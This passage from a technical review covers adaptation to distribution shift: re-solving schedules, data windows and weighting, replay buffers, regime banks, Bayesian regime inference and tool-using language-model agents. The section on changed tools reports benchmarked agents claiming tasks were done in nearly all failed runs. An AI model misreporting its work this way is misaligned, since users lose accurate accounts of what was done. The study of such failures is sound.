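Retraining changes the model that produces the forecasts. Re-solving runs the optimiser again with the latest forecasts or data. The shop can re-solve in a moment, but planning a carrier's routes or a manufacturer's production may require solving an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Large integer programmes can take a lot of computing time, and switching to the new plan also has costs.

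Ai, De Oliveira Barbalho and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Smart, Not Often*, study when to re-solve such problems. The constraints stay fixed, while the costs c_t vary from one period to the next and occasionally start to follow a new distribution. If x_t is the plan in use, x_t\* the best plan for that period and C the cost of one re-solve, they minimise

Σ (c_t · x_t − c_t · x_t\*) + C · (number of re-solves).

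The first part is regret measured against perfect foresight, so even an excellent policy cannot bring it to zero.

One reason to re-solve is that the distribution has changed. Re-solving can also help in a stable regime, because more observations give a better estimate of the costs, but this benefit shrinks quickly. If the shop had to estimate mean demand from scratch, ten days of data would leave a standard error of about 6 units, and halving that error would take 40 days of data. Ai and colleagues prove that the minimum gap between worthwhile re-solves grows as a regime continues.

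They also give a cost above which solving again within the same regime is never worthwhile. If a new solution can save at most about U per period, and the regime ends with probability ρ in each period, the saving lasts 1/ρ periods on average, so re-solving is not worthwhile when its cost C exceeds U/ρ.

The POC method first uses a change-point detector to find when the current regime began, and estimates costs only from data after that point. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on past data then decides whether to re-optimise. Its inputs include the age of the current plan, the number of observations used to make it, the number now available, and a measure of how far the plan is from optimal under the new cost estimates.

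With C set to 10, POC had the lowest total loss on all eight problem types, 2% to 17% below the next best method. The table shows the two parts of the loss separately for two of these problem types, each over a long run of decisions.

| Problem | Method | Re-solves | Cost of re-solving | Loss from plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General integer programme | ADWIN alarm | 74.1 | 741 | 2,006 | 2,747 |
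| General integer programme | POC | 18.9 | 189 | 2,091 | 2,280 |
| Combinatorial auction | Fixed schedule | 42.0 | 420 | 5,917 | 6,337 |
| Combinatorial auction | POC | 16.5 | 165 | 5,572 | 5,737 |

On the general problem, POC's plans were slightly worse than the ADWIN policy's, and its total loss was lower only because it re-solved a quarter as often. The same was true of the other four artificial problems. On the auction and on two routing problems built from New York transport data, its plans were also better. The size of POC's advantage therefore depends heavily on C, the penalty for each re-solve, which an organisation can only estimate. Setting C to 50 in POC when its true value was 5 raised the total loss by less than 25%.

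Ai and colleagues also adapted the forecasting method of Regol and colleagues, which did badly. On one problem it re-solved about 720 times, compared with 22 for POC. It was designed for eight decisions, and over the 1,000 in this test its small forecasting errors added up until they exceeded the cost of a re-solve. The method is better suited to a model that a firm reviews every quarter than to a plan that the firm could revise every minute.

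Re-solving constantly can lower earnings, even when it takes negligible computing time. Chen (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State*, analyses a planner that spends a limited budget over T rounds, where each action affects the state of the system in the next round. For example, a plan might overload a computing cluster in one round and let it recover in the next. If the planner re-solves between those rounds, the remaining budget will be slightly different, and the new plan may avoid overloading the cluster. Such a plan contains no instruction for leaving the overloaded state, so the cluster never recovers.

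Chen proves that in the worst case, a planner that re-solves every round loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T, while one that re-solves at a few well-chosen times loses only about √T. Over a period 100 times as long, the first planner's loss grows a hundredfold and the second's about tenfold. This gap appears only in borderline problems, where a tiny change in the remaining budget can change which actions the best solution uses. In other problems that meet Chen's conditions, both losses stay bounded as T grows, but re-solving less often still gave better results in his simulations.

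Nothing in Chen's model changes over time, and the planner can have exact probabilities, so the loss comes from abandoning plans halfway. A planner that re-solves often should therefore check that each new solution still includes the recovery steps the previous one relied on.

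## Refitting the model: what to keep and what to discard

An organisation that retrains its model must choose which records to use. Suppose mean demand at the shop falls from 100 to 60 and a CUSUM test raises an alarm five days later. The shop could estimate the new mean from those five days, but daily demand varies so much that the estimate would be rough. Adding older days would make the estimate steadier but too high, because those days come from before the fall.

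### How far back to look

Write M for the size of the fall, d for the number of days since it happened and σ for the standard deviation of daily demand. An average over the last w days, where w is at least d, includes w − d outdated days, which make it too high by M · (1 − d/w) on average. Its mean squared error is

M² · (1 − d/w)² + σ²/w.

As the window lengthens, the first term, the squared bias, grows and the second, the noise, shrinks. The table gives their sum five days after a fall, with σ = 20.

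| Days in the average | Error after a fall of 40 | Error after a fall of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 7 | 188 | 58 |
| 30 | 1,124 | 24 |
| 100 | 1,448 | 18 |

After the large fall, the shop should use only the five new days. After the small one, the 100-day average is the best of the four even though 95 of its days are outdated, because the resulting error of about 4 units does less harm than the noise in a five-day average. Ordering from five days of data costs the shop about 8 a day in regret after either fall. Ordering from 30 days costs nearly 80 a day after the large fall and about 2 after the small one.

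Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the break-even point. Using only the newest w of N observations reduces the error if the change is larger than

M\* = σ · √[(1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²)],

where ρ is the outdated share of all N observations and ρ_w the outdated share of the newest w. For the shop's choice between 5 and 30 days, M\* is 9.8 units. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) finds the same pattern for more complex models, including neural networks. Among windows that stay within the current regime, the longest is best, and reaching further back helps only if the change was small.

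The shop could also keep the 25 older days but give them less weight. By another formula from Yang and colleagues, the best combined weight for those days is 5% of the total after the large fall and 71% after the small one. These weights lower the errors only to 76 and 23, so a well-chosen window already provides most of the benefit.

In practice, the shop knows neither the size of the change nor its exact date. After the large fall, starting the window two days too early gives an error of 188, while starting it two days too late gives an error of 133. When a change is clearly large, a window that is slightly too short is therefore safer than one that is slightly too long.

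Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, let the data choose the window:

1. For each window length, compute the decision that would have been best over that window.
2. Compare it with the best decision for every shorter window, using only the data in the shorter window.
3. Reject the longer window if its decision does worse by more than a threshold that allows for chance.
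4. Use the longest window that remains.

The comparison uses the planner's own loss, so a change that doesn't affect the decision is no reason to discard data. For example, if the shop's demand became more erratic but its 60th percentile stayed at 105, the rule would tend to keep the older days.

Huang and Wang tested the rule on a newsvendor problem with real data, in which a hospital planner decides how many nurses to schedule each week and being one nurse short costs more than having one too many. Huang and Wang derived the demand for nurses from weekly emergency visits for vomiting in New York City between 2019 and 2023. Relying on data from more than six months earlier cost about twice as much as using only the previous week. The adaptive rule cost 3% to 64% less than the seven fixed windows they tried. On daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, it only matched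 the best fixed window, 30 days. A planner would not have known in advance that 30 days was best, but the rule also needs a threshold, and Huang and Wang used different settings for the two problems.

### Fading out old data

Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of old data gradually. In the version in *QueryMarket* (2026), an observation that is a steps old has weight λᵃ, with λ between 0 and 1, and the effective memory is 1/(1 − λ) steps. To estimate a mean, the shop needs to store only one number:

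new estimate = λ · old estimate + (1 − λ) · today's demand.

With λ = 0.9, the memory is ten days. Five days after the fall to 60, the days before the fall still carry 59% of the weight, and the mean squared error is about 579. After 20 days the error is about 45, compared with 20 for an average of only the new days.

Exponential forgetting is better suited to continuous change. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) reviews a 2013 result by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich that the best weights on past observations are close to exponential under continuous change, but after an abrupt break are constant within each regime and jump at the break. Because the date and size of a recent break are hard to estimate, the review suggests averaging forecasts made with several values of the forgetting factor λ, such as values between 0.96 and 0.99.

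### Reweighting old cases

Age is a poor reason to discard data if only the mix of cases has changed. Suppose a courier's trip still takes 30 minutes on dry days and 40 on wet ones, but 50% of days are wet this year, compared with 20% in the records. A model that predicts the same time for every day would learn 32 minutes from the records, but the average is now 35.

Importance weighting corrects this by counting each old case according to how common such cases have become. Let p(x) be the old frequency of input x and q(x) the new one. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) writes the weight as

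r(x) = q(x) / p(x),

and the fitted model g is the one that minimises

(1/n) · [r(x₁) · (y₁ − g(x₁))² + … + r(xₙ) · (yₙ − g(xₙ))²].

Here each wet day counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each dry day 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives the correct 35 minutes. A model with separate averages for wet and dry days would not need the weights. They help when a model is too simple to fit every kind of case and must fit some better than others.

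The method requires the old data to cover the new cases, so p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. If the records contain no snow, no weighting can show how snow affects the vans. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this condition and warns that weighting can greatly increase variance. For example, suppose one of 1,000 recorded days had snow and snow now falls on 10% of days. That one day gets a weight of 100, and the weighted average of all 1,000 days is about as precise as an unweighted average of 93 days. If a van also had a flat tyre that day, the model would treat the delay as an effect of snow.

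A common compromise is to use r(x)ᵃ as the weight, with a between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. When a is ½, the snowy day's weight falls from 100 to 10, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves the correction incomplete. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best exponent depends on facts the analyst does not know, such as how severe the shift is and how badly the model fits.

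All of this assumes that outcomes for a given input have stayed the same. If a competitor starts taking 40 of the shop's customers a day, reweighting past days by their weather won't correct the forecast.

### When the newest outcomes are missing

Recent records may be the most relevant but still lack the outcome the planner cares about. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) studies this problem in a system that recommends where in the Netherlands asylum seekers should live. The aim is to maximise the share of their first two years they spend in work. When people arrived in June 2018, complete two-year outcomes existed only for those who had arrived before June 2016, while one-year outcomes existed for arrivals up to June 2017.

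Their method uses the older arrivals to model how background and first-year employment together predict two-year employment. It then uses this relationship to estimate two-year employment for the newer arrivals, and fits the final model to those estimates. The mean squared error was 20% to 25% lower than with either the old two-year outcomes or the recent one-year outcomes alone. The placements it recommended also had the largest predicted gain in employment, although the gain was nearly as large with one-year outcomes alone.

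The method assumes that successive changes do not tend to cancel out. If the newer arrivals had come during a pandemic that had since ended, the older data alone might give better predictions. A firm like Zillow, which waited months for resale prices, could use the same approach if it had an early indicator that predicted the final price well.

### Discarding a robot's old experience

The same trade-off applies to a reinforcement learning agent's replay buffer. Yang studied it with a simulated walking robot controlled by DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. When his moving-baseline detector raises an alarm, the agent cuts its buffer from about 150,000 recorded steps to the newest 10,000. It keeps its policy and all the weights of its world model, and continues training.

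He compared this response with two others. One was a passive agent that kept the whole buffer and carried on training. The other agent restarted the part of the world model that predicts the effects of actions, but kept its policy and observation encoder. All three started from the same trained agent and faced either doubled gravity or halved motor strength. The table gives their average returns.

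| Change | Frames since the change | Passive | Fresh dynamics model | Old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The passive agent never recovered, because most of its training data described the old dynamics. The agent with a fresh dynamics model did badly at first because it had to learn the dynamics from scratch, but its later returns were close enough to the discarding agent's that Yang called the result a tie. Starting from the old weights is therefore useful even when the old data are harmful.

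When gravity rose by only half, discarding the old data made performance worse. The passive agent recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. As with the shop's fall of 4, the old data were only slightly wrong, and there were many more of them than new data.

The main comparison used one task, three runs per condition and a single starting agent. Yang also triggered the responses at the known time of the change. When he let the detector trigger the response under doubled gravity, the agent that discarded old data still beat the passive agent by about 203 in the later period.

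Yang and colleagues then ran a broader comparison on the same walking task, with five runs per condition. Their short buffer held the newest 10,000 steps throughout each run, not just after an alarm. They also tried a buffer designed to keep a broad range of past experience. The table gives average returns over the 90,000 frames after the change.

| Change | All experience | Newest 10,000 steps | Broad range |
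|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternating every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

When motor strength was halved, the short buffer did better if the change was permanent and the full buffer did better if it alternated, so the size of a change is not enough to decide what to keep. For permanent changes, the short buffer began to help somewhere between a 40% and a 50% loss of strength. The last row suggests that an agent that discards good data after a false alarm could reduce its return by about 200.

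The broad buffer did at least as well as the better of the other two under all three changes, though some differences are within the noise. It looks like a reasonable default when an agent's designers expect change but do not know what kind. Using prediction error to identify stale data worked less well. Giving less weight to steps that the model predicted poorly produced about the same returns as using all experience.

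### Updating a world model in use

*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained model after the change and starts with an empty buffer. In its planner, an encoder turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, a predictor estimates how actions will change those numbers, and a reward head scores the predicted situations. The planner searches for a promising sequence of actions and replans every few steps.

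Only the predictor learns during use. At each replanning step, it gets at most one small update, which reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the encoded images that followed. Freezing the encoder keeps the prediction targets stable, and freezing the reward head keeps the goal the same. The system doesn't need rewards during use, because it can check its predictions against the images.

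Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight changes in how simulated robots or objects move, each lasting 500 episodes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the adapting model's score is its average over all 500 episodes.

| Task | Change | Score, frozen model | Score, adapting model | Fall in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | Commands turn by 90° | 0.080 | 0.378 | 89% |
| Pushing a block | The block moves at 90° to the push | 0.127 | 0.555 | 45% |
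| Moving between rooms | Movements turn by up to 75°, depending on horizontal position | 0.557 | 0.728 | 89% |
| Moving between rooms | The same, depending on both coordinates | 0.211 | 0.725 | 99% |
| Two-joint arm | Joint commands mix by up to 155° | 0.367 | 0.619 | 77% |
| Two-joint arm | Joint commands mix by up to 165° in another pattern | 0.369 | 0.518 | 82% |
| Reaching above a cube | Commands on two axes also affect the third | 0.257 | 0.530 | 88% |
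| Reaching above a cube | Commands arrive late and on the wrong axes | 0.172 | 0.513 | 95% |
| Average | | 0.267 | 0.571 | 83% |

Average prediction error was again a poor guide to plan quality. Error fell least for the block that moved at 90° to the push, but the score for that block rose by the second-largest amount.

Adaptation helped mainly because the system kept its updates from one episode to the next. In a controlled comparison with the same number of updates, a version that kept them averaged 0.637, while one that reset to the original model before each episode averaged 0.273, barely better than no adaptation. In three of the four tasks, an episode lasts 50 steps and the system replans every five, so the version that reset made at most ten small updates before losing them.

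This also explains why *AdaJEPA*, a similar method that starts afresh in every episode, averaged only 0.297 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The *AdaJEPA* paper reports substantial gains from as little as one update per replanning step, but its planner had an image of the goal, which Zhang and colleagues removed.

On six of the eight changes, the best score during adaptation was within 0.08 of the score of a new model trained on 3,000 episodes of the changed dynamics. The two-joint arm scored much lower, at 0.758 and 0.688, compared with 0.999 for the new model. Updating when the dynamics had not changed made little difference on average, but it lowered the arm's score from nearly 1 to 0.944.

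Zhang and colleagues tested only one lasting change at a time, not a second change or a return to the original dynamics, and they did not measure how much the predictor had forgotten. After a second change, the growing buffer would fill with outdated data, as the buffer of Yang's passive agent did. The method would also fail if the robot's goal or the appearance of its surroundings changed, because the parts that handle them stay frozen.

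### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows it in a world model that learns several tasks in one grid-shaped environment. Without countermeasures, the model forgets almost everything from earlier tasks and predicts accurately only in the part of the environment where its current task takes place.

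*Before We Adapt* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: continuing to train on old experience, limiting changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, and adding new capacity for each task. Old data can therefore be worth keeping if the old regime may return, even when they are wrong for the current one.

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on small grid puzzles, one after another, to examine which part of an agent forgets. When the agent had no old experience to train on, its score on the first puzzle fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after it learned a second. When it kept all its experience and learned four puzzles, it retained three but scored only 0.25 to 0.51 on the other.

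The world model still distinguished successful steps in that puzzle from unsuccessful ones as well as it had just after learning them, but the policy no longer used this distinction. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning restored the skill in none of the three runs, while imitating the best quarter of the imagined attempts restored it in all three, without any new real experience of the puzzle.

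He also used imitation to prevent forgetting, by having the agent rehearse old puzzles in imagination while it learned new ones. All three runs then retained all four puzzles, with about 15% more computation. The puzzles were small and the runs few, but the results suggest that keeping old data can protect a world model without protecting the policy trained from it. Forgetting in the policy does less harm to a planner that searches with its world model at decision time, because such a planner relies less on a stored policy.

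### Storing a model for each regime

When regimes recur, a system can keep a separate model for each. Suppose the shop's demand averages 100 in term time and 60 in the holidays, and the system has 100 days of records from each. When the next holiday starts, the system only has to recognise which regime applies. After three days, choosing the regime whose mean is closer to the average of those days is right about 96% of the time. The stored estimate for the correct regime has a mean squared error of 4, while an estimate from five new days alone would have one of 80.

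Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, built such a bank for learning agents. Each regime has its own dynamics model, policy and store of experience. For every stored model, the agent runs a CUSUM test, which accumulates evidence that the model explains recent events better than the current one. Another test measures the evidence that none of the stored models fits. When a test passes its threshold, the agent loads the matching model or, if none fits, starts a new one.

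In one experiment, an agent with a bank of models controlled a simulated running robot that met headwinds, faulty joints and new target speeds. When it first met each condition, the agent did about as well as one with a single model. When conditions returned, it performed close to the best possible, while the single-model agent had to learn again. The agent with the bank used the same model for windy and normal conditions because the wind hardly changed the dynamics.

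Yang's agent with a fresh dynamics model behaves as such a bank would in a new regime. Its poor start shows the drawback of adding a new entry, but his experiment never returned to an earlier regime, so it could not show the benefit of keeping an old entry.

Even a simple store of past data can help when an earlier regime returns. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) studied a classifier that learns from a set of example rows supplied with each question. In the five batches after an earlier regime returned, its accuracy was between 0.17 and 0.51 when the set held only the newest rows, and at least 0.99 when it held rows from that regime's earlier period. But clearing the set after a detected change also restored accuracy within two batches, so a store is most useful where learning from new data is slow or expensive.

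Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, calculated how much reusing old data can reduce error. Suppose a mean changes S times over T observations but takes only M different values. If the learner discards its data after every change, its total error grows as σ√(ST). If it pools all past data from periods when the mean had the same value, the total error grows as σ√(MT). With 100 changes among four values, pooling can cut the error about fivefold.

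That calculation assumes every observation is filed under the right regime, but late detection misfiles some. If the shop takes five days to notice each holiday, it files those days under term time. If it also takes five days to notice the end of a 100-day holiday, the holiday record gets 95 days with a mean of 60 and five term-time days with a mean of 100, so its average is 62. Pooling ten such records would reduce the noise to about 0.6 units but leave the error of 2 units. In *Recall or Relearn?*, moving the boundaries between stored regimes by 200 rows turned a gain of 3.1 percentage points into a loss of 3.7.

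Gafni and colleagues therefore limit how much each stored block of data can influence later estimates. Their algorithm starts a new block at each alarm, reuses only blocks whose averages are compatible with recent data, and stops using a block once it reaches its limit. In their experiments, an intermediate limit gave the lowest error. They prove that the algorithm achieves nearly the full benefit of pooling if the number of changes grows no faster than roughly √T, and that no algorithm can if changes are much more frequent. The shop could also correct its records after each alarm by estimating when the change began and moving the days since then to the right regime.

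## Inferring the current regime while acting

Stored models are useful only if the system can identify the current regime, and it usually has to act before the evidence is conclusive. It can keep a probability for each possible regime, update the probabilities after every outcome, and choose the action with the best expected result under these probabilities.

### Updating the shop's belief

Suppose the shop knows two regimes. Mean demand is normally 100, but it drops to 60 whenever a nearby rival holds a sale. The standard deviation is 20 in both. One morning the shop gives the lower mean a probability of 5%. Bayes' rule updates the odds, which are the probability of the lower mean divided by that of the higher one:

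new odds = old odds · (likelihood of today's demand if the mean is 60) / (likelihood if the mean is 100).

For these two normal distributions, the ratio for demand d is exp(8 − d/10). Demand of 80 is equally likely in both regimes, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The table shows three days at the shop.

| Day's demand | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the mean is 60 | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
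| (start) | | 0.053 | 5% | 104 |
| 70 | 2.7 | 0.143 | 13% | 102 |
| 65 | 4.5 | 0.641 | 39% | 94 |
| 60 | 7.4 | 4.74 | 83% | 71 |

The last column uses the same critical ratio as before. If p is the probability of the lower mean, the shop orders the quantity q for which

p · F₆₀(q) + (1 − p) · F₁₀₀(q) = 0.6,

where F₆₀ and F₁₀₀ are the cumulative distributions of demand in the two regimes. After the second day, ordering 94 units has an expected profit of 397, compared with 389 for staying at 105 and 346 for switching to 65. At that point, a premature switch would cost far more than another day's wait.

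This version of the rule assumes that the regime never changes. After thirty days with demand of 100, it would take thirty days with demand of 60 to return the odds to their starting value. A shop that expects a change about every 250 days can instead move 1/250 of each regime's probability to the other before each update. The probability of the lower mean then starts every day at 0.4% or more, and three days with demand of 60 are enough to raise it above one half.

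### Regimes missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the regimes on the list. If mean demand is 80, an average day favours neither regime, so the odds move up and down at random. After 25 days under the simple rule, there is about a two-in-three chance that the shop is more than 99% sure of one of the two means, although both are wrong. Ordering 105 would then cost about 33 a day in regret, and ordering 65 about 39. If mean demand rises to 140, the shop soon becomes certain that the mean is 100, the closer of the two, and loses 136 a day.

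A high probability therefore shows only that a regime fits better than its rivals on the list. The shop should also test whether the regime fits the data well, for instance by running CUSUM on the residuals. It could also add a catch-all regime to the list. Suppose the shop gives a 90% probability to a mean demand of 100, 5% to a mean of 60 and 5% to an unknown mean, which it expects to be normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 40. Three days with demand of 140 would raise the probability of the catch-all regime to about 80%, and the shop would know that it needed a new estimate of mean demand.

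### Treating a shift as an intervention

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends this reasoning to a sequence of decisions by a planner that cannot see everything relevant. It consists of:

- states s, actions a and a reward R(s, a);
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state;
- observations o, where O(s′, o) is the probability of observing o in the new state s′;
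- a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

The planner keeps a belief b(s), a probability for every state, and uses it to choose actions. Those actions can affect how much it learns. If the shop records only sales and stocks 105 units, selling out is about 33 times as likely when mean demand is 100 as when it is 60. If it stocks 65, the ratio is only 2.4, so selling out is weaker evidence that the mean is 100. A POMDP planner includes the value of this information when it compares orders, so it can choose a larger order when the information justifies the extra stock.

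In Ceriscioli and Mohan's causal version, the state is a list of variables. Each has its own mechanism, which determines the variable's next value from the action and the few variables that directly influence it. A distribution shift is an intervention that changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. For their delivery rover, ice might change the wheels' grip but not the camera's range, so the planner could keep its model of the camera.

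A table of probabilities describes each intervention σ. Whenever the old mechanism would have produced value i, the new one produces value j with probability p_ij:

P(X = j; σ) = Σ_i p_ij · P(X = i).

If 90% of the rover's moves used to succeed and ice makes a third of those slip, the success rate falls to 60%.

Observations may not be enough to identify the intervention, as Ceriscioli and Mohan show with a coin. The same problem could affect the rover. Suppose its success rate on gravel rises from 50% to 75%. Perhaps half of the moves that used to fail now succeed, or perhaps all of them do, but half of the moves that used to succeed now fail. On tarmac, where 90% of moves used to succeed, the first explanation predicts a success rate of 95% and the second 55%. The planner should keep both explanations until the rover has driven on tarmac.

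The planner therefore needs a joint belief over states and shifts, which it updates after action a and observation o:

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) · [Σ_s b(s, σ) · T(s′ | s, a; σ)] / P(o | a, b).

This is Bayes' rule again. The sum predicts the next state under each possible shift, O measures how well the prediction fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief must cover the state and the shift jointly, because both can explain the same evidence. A late arrival might mean the road is icy or the tyres are worn, so finding the tyres in good condition makes ice more likely.

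### The value function and its cost

Suppose the shop's supplier offers only orders of 65, 85 or 105. If p is the probability that mean demand is 60, the expected profits are:

- 523 − 344p for an order of 105;
- 484 − 234p for an order of 85;
- 387 − 104p for an order of 65.

Each is a straight line in p, and the best achievable profit at any p is the highest of the three. Its graph is therefore piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight pieces and never bends downwards. The shop should order 105 when p is below about 36%, 85 when p is between about 36% and 75%, and 65 when p is higher.

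Many POMDP solvers rely on this shape. They store the value of a long plan as one number for each state, and a weighted average of these numbers gives the plan's value for any belief. The shape can be lost under more general kinds of uncertainty about the dynamics, but Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that it remains when the belief covers an unknown shift of the kind they describe.

Planning can still require a lot of computation, because a plan now needs a number for every combination of state and shift. If each of ten mechanisms can be normal or altered in one known way, each state needs 1,024 numbers, or 11 if at most one mechanism changes. If shifts can vary continuously, the numbers for each state become a function of the shift, which a solver may have to approximate.

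The number of plans grows even faster. With A actions, k possible observations and N plans for the remaining steps, adding one step produces up to A · Nᵏ plans. For three possible orders and two observations (sold out or not), the count rises from 3 to 27, then 2,187, then over 14 million. Solvers discard plans that are never the best, but too many can remain.

Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments or running times. Their proof extends a useful property of ordinary POMDPs but does not show that a solver would finish in time on a realistic problem. Their update also assumes one shift stays in force, so a planner facing repeated changes would need switching probabilities like the shop's.

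### Networks that adapt from context

A neural network can learn to adapt without an explicit list of regimes. Developers using in-context reinforcement learning train a network on many tasks and then freeze its weights. In use, the network's input includes its recent actions and their results, so new experience can still change its behaviour. One training method that Run and Ding describe, algorithm distillation, uses records of a learning algorithm improving at many tasks. The network learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the preceding history, and so learns to imitate the improvement.

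Run and Ding compare successful adaptation to a belief over possible tasks ξ:

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) · product over past steps of p_ξ(result | observation, action).

This formula gives every step equal weight whatever its age, as the shop's simple rule does. After a change, it combines evidence from two regimes as if they were one, so a longer history can slow adaptation. Run and Ding use the term "context inertia" for the corresponding failure in a network, in which a long record of the old regime outweighs new results and delays the change in behaviour.

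Evidence about adaptation to change is still limited. Run and Ding note that many evaluations measure performance on new tasks that then stay the same, and that theoretical guarantees usually assume a history from a stable family of tasks. Some tests that include changes are too easy because they announce the change or clear the history when it happens. Run and Ding suggest measuring inertia by varying the amount of old history while keeping the new evidence fixed.

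Language models can also adapt from context, including on problems much like the shop's. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined language models with a standard ordering formula. At each step the model received the demand history and its own notes. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash on 48 problems for each of two types of simulated demand. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock left over.

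| Method | Steady demand | Mean demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.802 | 0.557 |
| Language model alone | 0.653 | 0.567 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.771 | 0.611 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.780 | 0.656 |

After a fall in demand, the best method used the model to estimate demand and the formula to set the order. When demand was steady, the formula alone did better, partly because the model sometimes classified noise as a shift. The formula weighted all past demand equally, so a version with a change detector would have been a stronger alternative.

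The model was much worse at choosing quantities. As the critical ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods that ended with leftover stock should have risen substantially. It rose from 47% to 60% with the formula alone, but only from 74% to 76% with the model alone. A language model that recognises a new regime may therefore still need an optimiser to turn its forecast into an order.

### Agents whose tools have changed

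Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a calendar or a booking service. Their plans draw on training, saved notes and the current conversation, any of which can be out of date. Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the release histories of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software. By the latest versions, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools.

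In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes without warning. They built a calendar, a task list and an email service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored an event's participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". An agent first completed a task with one version, then received a similar task with the same version or the other one. If it used the old field name, the calendar accepted the request but saved the event without participants. The table gives average success rates for six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, with ranges covering different kinds of change.

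| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives the range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Outdated experience was worse than none. When the documentation was complete, agents with experience searched it before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was current. They reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. In one run, the agent noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed the field for an event's length, but used the field anyway because it had worked before.

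Agents without experience relied on defaults, presumably learned in training. When the documentation did not explain how the calendar numbered months, they always succeeded if January was month 1, but only 40% of the time if it was month 0.

Xu and colleagues also ran a test close to the one for context inertia. As the number of earlier tasks with the old version rose from one to three to ten, success after the change fell from 46% to 33% to 26%. Compared with current experience, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it stayed in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent kept it in notes or saved scripts.

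Agents can also keep using a tool that returns failures. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session, and calls to the other two returned a failure. The table shows the share of turns after the second change in which each model completed its task.

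| Model | Same group keeps working | A group that never worked before takes over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 adapted best partly because it often called several groups in the same turn. This takes more calls but makes it more likely that one of them works.

In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed tools from a simulated online shop. GPT-5's success rate fell from 56% to 45%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Li and colleagues also gave agents records or summaries of work with earlier versions of the shop. Most models then made fewer calls but were no more successful, and some did worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from both records and summaries, while Claude Opus 4.5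 benefited only from the full records.

An agent's score can fall after its tools change for reasons other than outdated knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% after five rounds of changes to the tools. But the agents had no earlier experience with the original tools, and the researchers had written the tasks for those tools. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing tools had little effect, so the later versions may have been harder to use.

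### Which corrections worked

Xu and colleagues tested several remedies on agents with outdated experience. Announcing the update and adding a version number to every tool raised the success rate only from 46% to 50%. A general instruction to check the documentation, given in the system prompt at the start of the conversation, lowered it to 29%, because agents followed the instruction for the first task but rarely for the second. The table shows the results when the instruction came with the second request.

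| Instruction with the request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Search the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Check the saved result afterwards | 91% | 69% |

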